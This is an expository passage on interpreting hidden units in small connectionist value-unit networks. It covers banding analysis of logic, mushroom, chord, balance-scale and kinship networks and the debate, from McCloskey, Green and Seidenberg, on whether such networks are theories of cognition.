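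Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, gives a geometric reason to expect bands. A logistic unit responds most to one extreme pattern, with every excitatory input as high as possible and every inhibitory input as low as possible, whereas a value unit responds most to a family of patterns, all those whose weighted sum equals $\mu$. Patterns whose weighted sums differ from $\mu$ by the same amount form further families, each with its own activation.

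This explanation is incomplete, because patterns with the same weighted sum also give the same activation in a logistic unit. A bell-shaped unit also gives the same activation for sums equally far above and below $\mu$, and an activation near 0 for any sum much more than 1 away from $\mu$.

### From dots to definite features

Berkeley sets out the method in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units.
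2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again and record each hidden unit's activation.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Each pattern is one dot, and its horizontal position shows the activation. Its height is random and only keeps the dots from covering one another.
4. Mark the bands, where dots crowd together with gaps between the crowds.
5. Find each band's definite features.

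A definite feature is a property of the input that all the patterns in a band share. It can be unary, meaning that one input bit has the same value throughout the band, or binary, meaning that two input bits are always equal or always opposite. Simple statistics are enough to identify both kinds, because a constant bit has a standard deviation of 0 and the bits in such a pair have a correlation of 1 or −1.

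Consider a value unit with a weight of 1 from A and −1 from B, tuned to 0:

| A | B | Summed input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.04 |

The unit's plot has two bands. Both inputs vary within each band, but A always equals B in the upper band and always differs from B in the lower one. These two binary features describe the unit completely. A logistic unit with the same weights and no bias would have three levels: 0.50 when the inputs are equal, 0.73 for A alone and 0.27 for B alone.

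### A network for classifying arguments

The group's main demonstration used 576 short arguments that Bechtel and Abrahamsen had devised. In each argument, the first premise joins two letters by "if ... then", "or" or "not both ... and". A second premise and a conclusion follow, each with one letter, and any letter may be negated. One example is "If A then B; A; therefore B" (modus ponens). The network had to identify which of four types each argument was and whether it was valid. It had 14 input, ten hidden and three output units. Dawson reports that nine of the ten hidden units had distinct bands.

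Hidden unit 8 was the easiest to interpret. Two input units, numbered 3 and 4, coded the connective, and both were constant within each of its bands:

| Band | Arguments | Mean activation | Inputs 3 and 4 | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if ... then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both ... and |

A value unit tuned to 0 gives the same three activations if its weights are −0.25 from input 3, 1.08 from input 4 and 0 from every other input. These weights are invented to fit the table. The summed input is then 1.08 for "or", 0.83 for "if ... then" and −0.25 for "not both ... and".

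Berkeley concluded that the unit was a detector of the connective. The bands correspond to the three connectives, but the first two, A and B, have very similar activations. If the unit's weight to an output unit is 1, going from band A to band B changes the output unit's summed input by 0.08, which would lower a value unit's activation from its peak of 1 to 0.98. With a weight of 5, it would fall to 0.60. So the network may use the unit to distinguish all three connectives or mainly to pick out "not both ... and", depending on the outgoing weights, which Berkeley did not report.

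Unit 3 was harder to interpret, and more typical. Its band A, at an activation of 0.00, contained 456 arguments with no definite features. Band C, at 0.99, had 86 arguments in which the second premise repeated the second letter of the first premise and the conclusion repeated the first letter. Band B, at 0.81, had 12 arguments with the same arrangement of letters, but the connective was always "or" and only the first letter was negated, as in "Not A or B; B; therefore A". The three counts total 554, 22 short of 576, so either Berkeley's table contains an error or some arguments fell outside all three bands.

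Every argument in band B also fits the description of band C, so the definite features of band C, though true of all its members, are not enough to place an argument there. Something else must determine which arguments with that arrangement of letters produce 0.99 and which produce 0.81.

### The network's rule for modus ponens

The group then described each argument by the bands it fell into across all ten hidden units. Every valid modus ponens argument produced the same sequence, with band B in units 2, 7 and 8 and band A in the other seven. By collecting the definite features of those bands, they obtained something close to the textbook rule:

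| Condition | Textbook rule | Features of the network's bands |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if ... then" | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise repeats the first letter | Yes | Yes |
| Those two letters are both negated or both not | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion repeats the second letter | Yes | Yes |
| Those two letters are both negated or both not | Yes | No |

This is the method's most impressive result, because nobody gave the network the rule. Berkeley attributed the missing condition to the restricted training set, which the network could classify without it. If so, the network might classify "If A then B; A; therefore not B" as valid, since this invalid argument meets the other four conditions.

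But the condition may be missing because of how the group collected the features. Suppose one unit has a band for patterns in which A and B are not both on, and another has a band for patterns in which at least one of them is on. Neither band has a definite feature, yet any pattern in both bands must have exactly one of A and B on, which makes the two inputs opposite. A list of features compiled band by band can therefore omit a condition that several bands impose together. Testing the network on arguments like the invalid one above would show whether it ignores the negation, but Berkeley doesn't report such a test.

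### Edible by default

Dawson and Medler applied the method to a much larger data set, 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms from 23 species. Each description had 21 features, including smell, gill size and habitat. The network had four hidden value units, numbered 0 to 3, and one output value unit that had to turn on for the 4,208 edible cases and stay off for the 3,916 that were poisonous or of unknown edibility. It learned every case in 108 sweeps.

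Unit 1 responded to foul-smelling mushrooms, and unit 3 to a combination of features found in inedible ones. Unit 2 responded to groups of related mushrooms, some of them poisonous and some edible. Unit 0 responded strongly to certain edible mushrooms, many of which smelled of almond or anise. Four combinations of bands covered all the edible cases:

| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible cases |
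|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

In band A, a unit barely responds. Dawson and Medler concluded that the network accepted nearly 97 per cent of the edible mushrooms simply because it detected nothing poisonous about them.

The design of the network explains much of this. Dawson and Medler fixed every bias at 0, which for a value unit means that $\mu$ is 0. When all four hidden units are silent, the output unit receives 0 and comes fully on. They had also chosen "on" to mean edible, so the design made edible the default answer. If they had used "on" for inedible, a silent hidden layer would have meant inedible. Training determined which features the network treated as signs of poison.

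The same activation function explains the three smaller rules, in which units 0 and 2 are both active. Suppose a mushroom makes unit 2 send 3 to the output unit, which alone would turn the output off. If unit 0 also sends −3, the total is 0 and the output comes on. Dawson and Medler describe this as an AND operation because both units have to be active, but their signals also have to cancel. An output of at least 0.9 requires a total within 0.18 of 0, which would explain why only certain bands of the two units go together.

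The bands had many definite features. The description of band H of unit 2 begins with ten properties that all its mushrooms share, including free gills and a white veil. It then gives conditions, for example that mushrooms with bruises smell of almond or anise and those without smell foul or musty. Free gills and a white veil also appear in the description of unit 3's two upper bands, which contain only inedible mushrooms. The species in a band may happen to share a property even if the unit has no weight from it. To find which properties matter, one would have to change them one at a time and see whether the activation leaves the band.

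### "Not both" and other missing features

Some simple properties can't be definite features. In the example network, H1 is a logistic unit, but its activations still form two bands on a plot from 0 to 1. The upper band contains the four patterns with A and B both on, so it has two unary features. The lower band contains the other twelve patterns, whose common property is that A and B are not both on. This band has no definite features, because A and B are each on in four of its patterns and off in eight, the correlation between them is −0.5, and C and D vary freely.

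*Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000) describes plotting a unit's summed input instead of its activation, which would help here. H1's lower band would split into eight patterns at −5, where exactly one of A and B is on, and four at −15, where both are off. The description of the band would change from "not both" to "exactly one or neither", and each part would have definite features. However, these sums give activations of 0.007 and 0.0000003, and the output unit responds to them in almost the same way, so the new description would rest on a distinction that the network barely uses.

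H2 shows that this doesn't always work. Its lower band contains every pattern with at least one input on. Plotting the summed input splits this band by how many of the four inputs are on, but across the patterns with exactly one on, no bit is constant and no pair is perfectly correlated. Definite features describe only single bits and pairs, so they can't express most properties that involve a count.

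Trained networks use such properties. Dawson describes a network with three hidden value units that learned to sort 48 chords into four types, with one input unit for each of the twelve notes. Its third hidden unit had a weight of 0.75 from every second note of the scale and −0.77 from the six notes in between, and it was tuned to −0.03. A chord's effect on the unit depends only on how many of its notes come from each set of six:

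| Chord | Notes from the two sets | Summed input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major seventh or sixth | 2 and 2 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Major triad | 2 and 1 | 0.73 or −0.79 | 0.16 |
| Dominant seventh | 3 and 1 | 1.48 or −1.56 | 0.00 |

The unit has three perfectly sharp bands, but none has a definite feature. Each band includes chords in all twelve keys, so no note is always present or absent and no two notes are always equal or opposite. In this case the explanation comes from the weights, which the band method doesn't examine.

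In the logic network, the group concluded that bands near zero with no definite features contained the patterns that the unit's other bands were not sensitive to. This is reasonable for H1 but doesn't cover every case. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, interpreted a network that answered questions about family relationships and found that most of its bands could be described only with an "or", such as the spouse of one person or a parent of another. They wrote that bands with a simple meaning of their own, like those of the logic network, are rare in networks of value units.

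### How much of the banding comes from the inputs

According to Dawson and Medler, the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of logistic networks. Dawson later reported that Berkeley and Gunay had found bands in some logistic networks in 2004, and that some networks of value units have none. He thought banding probably depended on both the kind of network and how the problem was coded.

On-off inputs always produce separate levels, because a finite number of patterns can produce only a finite number of sums. The code project cybertronai reproduces an early example from *Parallel Distributed Processing* in which a single logistic hidden unit must respond differently to four input patterns. Because the output units receive input only from this hidden unit, training gives it four distinct levels. These are bands only in a loose sense, since each contains a single pattern.

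Discrete inputs alone are not enough to produce a few well-filled bands. Suppose a value unit tuned to 0 has weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from four on-off inputs. The sixteen patterns produce sixteen different sums, from 0 to 1.5. Ten of the activations are spread between 0.08 and 1, and the other six fall below 0.05. Those six form a band near zero on the plot, but they do so because the tail of the bell curve is flat, not because the patterns have anything in common. Four equal weights would produce only five levels. Bands away from zero therefore suggest that the weights contain regularities, such as equal, opposite or zero values.

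The bands may also reflect regularities in the training set. The logic problems use each connective exactly 192 times. The thousands of mushroom cases are variations on 23 species, so the inputs come in families before the network processes them. Plotting the same hidden units before training would show how much of the banding was already there. Neither Berkeley nor Dawson and Medler report such a comparison.

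The experimenter also decides where one band ends and the next begins, which Berkeley called arguably the most crucial step in the method. A single misplaced pattern can remove a definite feature. For example, if an input is on in all 192 patterns of a band, adding one pattern in which it is off means that the input is no longer a definite feature of that band.

Narrower bands contain fewer patterns, so more definite features appear by chance. In a band of two patterns, every input is either constant or perfectly correlated with every other input that varies. Five random patterns over 14 inputs would have about six definite features by chance. Twelve would have about 0.05 on average, so the features in unit 3's small band in the logic network are probably not accidental. But real training patterns resemble one another more than random ones do, which makes accidental features more likely.

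### Clusters in place of bands

Gunay's *Generate Inputs Sets* (2000) lists cluster analysis alongside banding as a way of grouping input patterns by their hidden activity. Dawson and several colleagues used cluster analysis the same year on a second mushroom network, which Dawson describes in *Mind Body World*. They treated each mushroom's five hidden activations as a point and applied k-means clustering, which divides the points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closer to the centre of its own group than to any other. Because the clustering uses all the hidden units together, it can find groups that no single unit separates.

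The experimenter still has to choose the number of groups. Dawson's team used the smallest number for which all the mushrooms in a group produced the same response from the network, which was twelve. This rule is sensible because it ties the groups to the network's behavior.

They had trained this network to give a reason as well as an answer. A procedure with five tests, starting with smell, can classify all the mushrooms and can end in nine ways. One output unit indicated whether a mushroom was edible, and nine others indicated which ending applied. Training took 8,699 sweeps, compared with 108 for the first network. Each of the twelve groups corresponded to exactly one of the nine endings, and three of the endings had two groups each.

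The stopping rule may guarantee most of the relationship that Dawson calls amazing. A different output unit turns on for each ending, so if "the same response" covers all ten output units, a group can't contain mushrooms with different endings. The more informative result is that twelve groups were enough, since the rule would have allowed many more.

### Checking the rules

In the published accounts of the logic network and the first mushroom network, the rules come from the patterns the networks were trained on. The accounts don't report testing the rules on new cases, or changing a hidden unit's activation to see whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. Piercey and Dawson state what would happen if one unit in their family network were missing, but they don't report removing it.

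Such tests would have been easy to run. If Dawson and Medler's account is right, ablating unit 0 should make their network reject the 144 edible mushrooms covered by the three smaller rules and leave its answers for the other 4,064 unchanged. One could also move a hidden unit's activation from the middle of one band to the middle of another while holding the other units fixed. For unit 8 of the logic network, this would show whether the difference between 0.03 and 0.11 affects the output.

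The group later interpreted value units in networks for tasks such as judging distances between cities in Alberta. *Artificial Neural Networks and Music* concedes that logistic networks are sometimes easier to interpret. In some of its recent work, the group relies mainly on the weights instead of the bands. Dawson and colleagues trained 60 networks of value units from random starting weights on three musical tasks, with twelve inputs for the notes of the scale. They compared the weights into each of the 240 hidden units with six cosine waves, which complete between one and six cycles over the twelve notes. The average correlation was 0.91 with the best-fitting wave and 0.28 with the next best.

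The regularity recurred across different starting weights, which is stronger evidence than one interpreted network can give, but the gap between the two figures exaggerates it. Together, the six waves can reproduce any variation among twelve weights, so their squared correlations always add up to 1, and a high value for one forces the others down. A better baseline for 0.91 is about 0.65, the correlation that randomly chosen weights would have with the best-fitting of the six waves.

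## Whether an interpreted network is a theory of cognition

Psychologists trained these networks to explain how people think, so besides knowing how a network works, they need a reason to believe that people do the task in the same way. In the 1990s, critics argued that trained networks explain nothing about the mind, largely because nobody could say how the networks worked. Researchers who interpreted networks thought they could answer this objection.

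### McCloskey's argument

McCloskey's article of 1991, *Networks and Theories*, is the usual starting point. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory of a mental ability, such as reading aloud, has to say how people produce the performance.
2. A trained network may match the performance, but its builder usually can't say how it does so.
3. A builder who offers only the network has therefore not offered a theory.
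4. The network isn't a simulation of a theory either, because a simulation works out the consequences of a theory that somebody has already stated.

A theory of how a network works should identify which weights matter. For the example network, it should also include the fact that reversing H1's signs leaves what the network does unchanged. A list of weights doesn't include either, which answers an objection one could make to the second premise, that the weights are already a complete account of how the network works.

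The conclusion applies only to networks that nobody has interpreted, because the second premise is false of the others. McCloskey also accepted that networks may help researchers develop theories. Berkeley presents the argument as a threat that holds if nobody can analyse trained networks in detail. In 1992 Robinson suggested that we may have to accept mature networks as inexplicable, which would make the threat permanent. The interpreted networks for logic problems and mushrooms are evidence against Robinson's suggestion as a general claim, though both networks are small.

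### Seidenberg's general principles

Seidenberg's 1993 reply, *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, distinguishes two ways of using networks. Researchers can use them to implement a theory they already hold, as they would a statistical tool, or they can treat connectionism as a small set of general principles and try to derive findings in many domains from them. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, explains that Seidenberg considered the second approach the explanatory one, because researchers have reasons to accept its principles apart from the findings they want to explain.

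Seidenberg's example was the network for reading aloud that he and McClelland had published in 1989. They claimed that readers need no explicit mental list of words, and that one mechanism handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words, where the traditional theory had two. One can state both claims without explaining what any hidden unit does.

The example network has separate units for the rule and the exception, which is closer to what a two-mechanism theory would predict, even though a single network might seem to support a one-mechanism theory. Checking whether a network has one mechanism requires looking inside it, so McCloskey's second premise becomes relevant again.

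### Why the theory needs unit 123

Green (1998) renewed the criticism in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, published in *Psycoloquy*, an electronic journal that invited commentaries on its articles. Within two weeks the journal had published four commentaries and two of Green's replies.

Green argued that every unit and connection in a network is a theoretical postulate, as genes were for Mendel, but that few of them have a specific role. Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Psychologists' short-term and long-term memory stores also have separate roles, and without either one the theory would fail to predict particular findings. A modeller asked to justify "unit 123" would probably admit that the network could do without it. And if a network of 326 units matched human performance, nobody would conclude that the mind uses 326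 units, because 325 or 350 might have done as well. The modeller could reply that only the general architecture matters, but hardly any result could refute a claim that general.

Green compared the modeller to a historian who trains a network to predict whether political unrest will end in revolution. The network has 72 hidden units and gets every case right, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions unless somebody can interpret those units. The only alternative he saw was to treat the units as literal models of neurons. But most units excite some of the units they feed and inhibit others, and few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

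Green's test of a postulate is whether losing it causes a specific loss of performance, which amounts to ablation. H1 and H2 pass this test in the original example network. If a second copy of H1 is added, neither copy passes, but "something that detects A and B together" still does, whether one unit or two do the detecting. Green's objection therefore works against treating single units as a theory's postulates, but it has much less force against postulating functions, which may take several units to carry out.

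Goldsmith gave a similar answer in the *Psycoloquy* exchange: "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models." On this view the theory is in the article, where the modeller states which properties of the network matter. Plaut and Shallice studied a network that imitated deep dyslexia, a disorder in which readers confuse words that look alike and also words with related meanings. They varied the architecture, the training procedure and the way they tested the damaged network, and both kinds of error kept appearing. All the versions shared attractors for familiar word meanings, which are patterns of activity that the network returns to from similar patterns. This is a good reply to the charge that most of a network is optional, because Plaut and Shallice found out by experiment which parts were optional.

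Grainger and Jacobs (1998), in *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, recommended avoiding the problem by using networks in which every unit stands for something definite, such as a letter or a word. These networks are easier to read, but because the modeller assigns the meanings in advance, researchers can't find a representation in the units that nobody had thought of. Such networks serve mainly to make an existing theory precise, which is the first of Seidenberg's two uses.

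Green's later article, *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001), calls the units of connectionist networks "strictly speaking, uninterpretable". One of his examples was his own LOGINET2, a network that rewrites logical expressions, such as "if p then q" as "not p or q". He trained it on 80 per cent of the standard transformations and it got the remaining 20 per cent right, but he held that nobody could describe its hidden units in logical terms. By then Berkeley and his colleagues had described most of the hidden units in their own logic network in such terms. Their result shows that Green's statement is too general, though it doesn't show that LOGINET2 is interpretable, because their network used a different kind of unit on a different task.

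### A theory of the balance scale

Dawson replied to McCloskey by interpreting a network and testing the interpretation on people. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, describe a case based on a task that Piaget used with children. Weights hang from one peg on each side of a beam, and the child predicts which side will go down or whether the beam will balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the two products, called torques. Three weights on peg 2 have a torque of 6 and one weight on peg 5 has a torque of 5, so the side with three weights goes down.

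Siegler proposed in 1976 that children go through four stages. They first compare only the weights, then consider distance when the weights are equal, then answer without a consistent rule when weight and distance conflict, and finally compare torques. Earlier modellers had tried to build networks that reproduced these stages. Dawson and Zimmerman instead trained a network to solve the task and then examined how it did so.

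The network had 20 input units, four hidden value units and two output units, one for each side of the beam. The training set contained all 625 problems with one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side. After 4,120 sweeps the network got every problem right. No hidden unit coded weight alone or distance alone. Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that a unit can't multiply its inputs because it only adds them. They therefore tried a simpler rule, which adds weight and distance on each side and compares the two totals. Ignoring signs, three units' summed inputs correlated at 0.97 with the difference between these totals and at 0.92 with the difference in torque, while the fourth unit's correlated at 0.92 and 0.87. They concluded that the hidden units were computing the additive rule, and that this rule solves all 625 problems.

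Adding weight and distance on each side and comparing the sums doesn't always give the right answer. One weight on peg 4 balances two weights on peg 2 because both torques are 4, but the sums are 5 and 4, so the additive rule wrongly predicts that the beam will tip. The rule gets 573 of the 625 problems right and 52 wrong. The network made no mistakes, so it can't have been relying on that rule alone.

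A unit that only adds can still multiply if it adds logarithms. The inputs represent each number of weights and each peg separately, so training could make a unit's summed input rise by 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 or 1.61 for pegs 1 to 5. These are the natural logarithms of the peg numbers. If the unit treated the weights in the same way and the right side had the opposite sign, its summed input would be

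$$\ln\frac{\text{left weight}\times\text{left distance}}{\text{right weight}\times\text{right distance}}$$

This is positive exactly when the left side goes down. The table compares the correlations each rule would produce with the network's correlations.

| What the unit adds up | Correlation with the difference in sums | Correlation with the difference in torque |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and distance | 1.00 | 0.95 |
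| Their logarithms | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Three of the network's four hidden units | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The match is striking, but it doesn't show whether the unit follows the additive or the logarithmic rule, because an additive unit with some unrelated variation in its input would give the same two figures. Telling them apart would require looking at the trained weights. The difference matters for psychology because the additive rule suggests that people might manage the task without multiplying, while the logarithmic rule is just the textbook method in another form.

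### Testing the interpretation on people

Dawson and Zimmerman also used k-means clustering to group the problems by their hidden activations. They found seven clusters: three for problems where the left side goes down, three for the right side and one for balance. The clusters on each side differed in the size of the torque difference and didn't follow Siegler's problem types. This led to the prediction that people should take longer when the two torques are close, whatever the problem type. In Zimmerman's 1999 doctoral research, adults' response times depended on torque difference and not on Siegler's types. Pilot studies with eight-year-olds showed the same trend.

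Unlike most interpretations, this one yielded a prediction that could have failed. But the prediction is weak support for this particular network, because any process that needs more time to compare close quantities would lead to the same prediction, whether it used sums, torques or logarithms. Dawson and Zimmerman also mention earlier findings of sensitivity to torque difference, by Ferretti and Butterfield (1986) in people and by Shultz and Schmidt in a different kind of network.

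A more useful test would use problems on which the rules disagree. With two weights on peg 3 and one on peg 5, the torques are 6 and 5, but adding weight and distance gives 5 and 6. Someone who adds would expect the wrong side to go down.

This answers McCloskey's objection that nobody can say anything about how the network works, even if the additive rule turns out to be wrong. But the theory that Zimmerman tested is about people, and the evidence for it comes from people, so it would be equally true or false if nobody had ever trained the network. The network was a source of ideas about where to look, which is the role McCloskey had allowed it.

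### When two networks have different explanations

A network and a person can give the same answers by different methods. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, describes this in Pylyshyn's terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their inputs and outputs match, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. His example is a way of multiplying that he says pocket calculators use. It repeatedly halves one number, dropping any remainder, and doubles the other. For 13 × 12, the halves are 13, 6, 3 and 1 and the doubles are 12, 24, 48 and 96. Adding the doubles that stand beside odd numbers gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The method that children learn at school always gives the same answers but uses a different procedure, so the two are only weakly equivalent.

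Two networks can give the same answers in different ways, as the hand-drawn and trained networks for exclusive-or did. If both were models of a person, their interpretations would be rival hypotheses. The person's correct answers would fit both, but errors might distinguish them, because removing the hidden unit makes the hand-drawn network wrong when both inputs are on and the trained network wrong when both are off.

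Berkeley recommends looking for input properties that every network trained on a task comes to use, and then testing whether people use them too. This is sensible, but networks may use the same properties only because the task requires it. As he points out, any network that judges a mixed set of logical arguments has to register whether the connective is "or" or "if ... then". We already knew the problem required this, so we learn very little about people by finding a unit for the connective.

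Berkeley also offers a reason to expect trained networks to resemble minds. Evolution produces untidy solutions that work, such as the giant panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone. Researchers prefer tidy solutions, but back-propagation can produce any solution that lowers the error. However, solutions can be untidy in many ways, and the argument doesn't imply that back-propagation and evolution would arrive at the same one. Berkeley accepts that only comparisons with the behaviour of living subjects can show whether they use the same solution as a network.

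### Symbols and subsymbols

Even if an interpretation is right, it may be unclear what sort of theory it supports. Smolensky proposed in 1988 that networks work at a lower level than the older symbolic models, with what he called subsymbols. A subsymbol is the activity of a single unit. Many subsymbols together represent what one symbol would, and they take part in arithmetic instead of symbolic operations.

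Berkeley thought the logic network made the gap between symbols and subsymbols look smaller. Each dot in a density plot is a single unit's activation, so it is a subsymbol by Smolensky's definition. But a dot for unit 8 also indicates the connective. Vera and Simon had written that "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote", and by that definition the dot is a symbol as well. Touretzky and Pomerleau also required a symbol to have combinatorial power, meaning that it can combine with others into larger expressions. Berkeley conceded that the dots fail this test. He left the choice of definition open and claimed only that, on Vera and Simon's broader definition, symbols and subsymbols may differ less than people had supposed.

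### A kinship network with coarse coding

Piercey and Dawson replied with a variation on Hinton's family-tree problem. They used six families with identical trees. Each family allowed 52 questions, such as "Who is Victoria's father?", for a total of 312. Nine input units identified the person: three for the family, one for sex, two for generation and three to distinguish people of the same generation. Unlike Hinton's input code, this one supplied features such as generation. Twelve more input units identified the relationship. Six hidden value units fed nine output units, which identified the answer in the same code as the person in the question.

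The network learned all the answers in 2,734 sweeps. Two hidden units, 0 and 4, dealt only with the family, and their activations carried its code through to the output. The other four ignored the family and dealt with places in the tree. For the question about Victoria's father, those four units fall into these bands:

| Hidden unit | Questions in the band | Number per family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Various, but never about an aunt or uncle | 26 |
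| 2 | Victoria's mother or father | 2 |
| 3 | A parent of Victoria or of one other person, or a husband or wife in the first generation | 6 |
| 5 | Any nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband | 26 |

Each of the four bands also includes other questions, but only this question belongs to all four. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of things but the overlap between units is precise. For example, if one unit is on for the numbers 1 to 6 and another for 5 to 10, knowing that one of them is on leaves at least six possibilities, but when both are on the number must be 5 or 6.

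Piercey and Dawson thought networks of value units were an excellent illustration of the difference between symbolic and subsymbolic processing, for two reasons. First, few bands have a simple meaning of their own, so one usually has to consider several units together before anything resembling a symbol appears. Second, even when a band does have a simple meaning, the output units combine it with others by arithmetic rather than by symbolic operations.

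### The definition each side needs

Berkeley's argument depends on Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol as anything that denotes. Under that definition, the kinship network doesn't refute him, because a band for "Victoria's mother or father" denotes something, even if no traditional theory would have a symbol for it. But the definition is so broad that almost any interpretable state of any machine would be a symbol.

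Piercey and Dawson need a narrower definition, close to that of Touretzky and Pomerleau. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, had likewise argued that traditional theories, unlike connectionist ones, require representations with a combinatorial structure. For example, the same symbol for "mother" should appear in "Victoria's mother" and "Colin's mother". Unit 5 doesn't meet this requirement, because questions about mothers fall into two of its bands, depending on whose mother it is, and questions about wives fall into three.

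The objection that the network only does arithmetic is weaker. A digital computer runs symbolic programs by switching voltages, so a numerical process doesn't rule out symbols at a higher level. The kinship network also has some combinatorial structure at the level of groups of units. Two units represent the family and four represent the place in the tree, so the network can reuse the same four for all six families.

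One could test how far the network's separate treatment of family extends by adding a seventh family. Three bits allow eight family codes, and the network learned six. The new family would get a spare code, and the network would be queried for Victoria's father in that family without further training. If the output gave the right place in the tree and the new family's code, the network would have learned to combine any family with any place. If it gave the right place but the code of one of the six old families, the network's separate treatment of family would cover only the families it was trained on.
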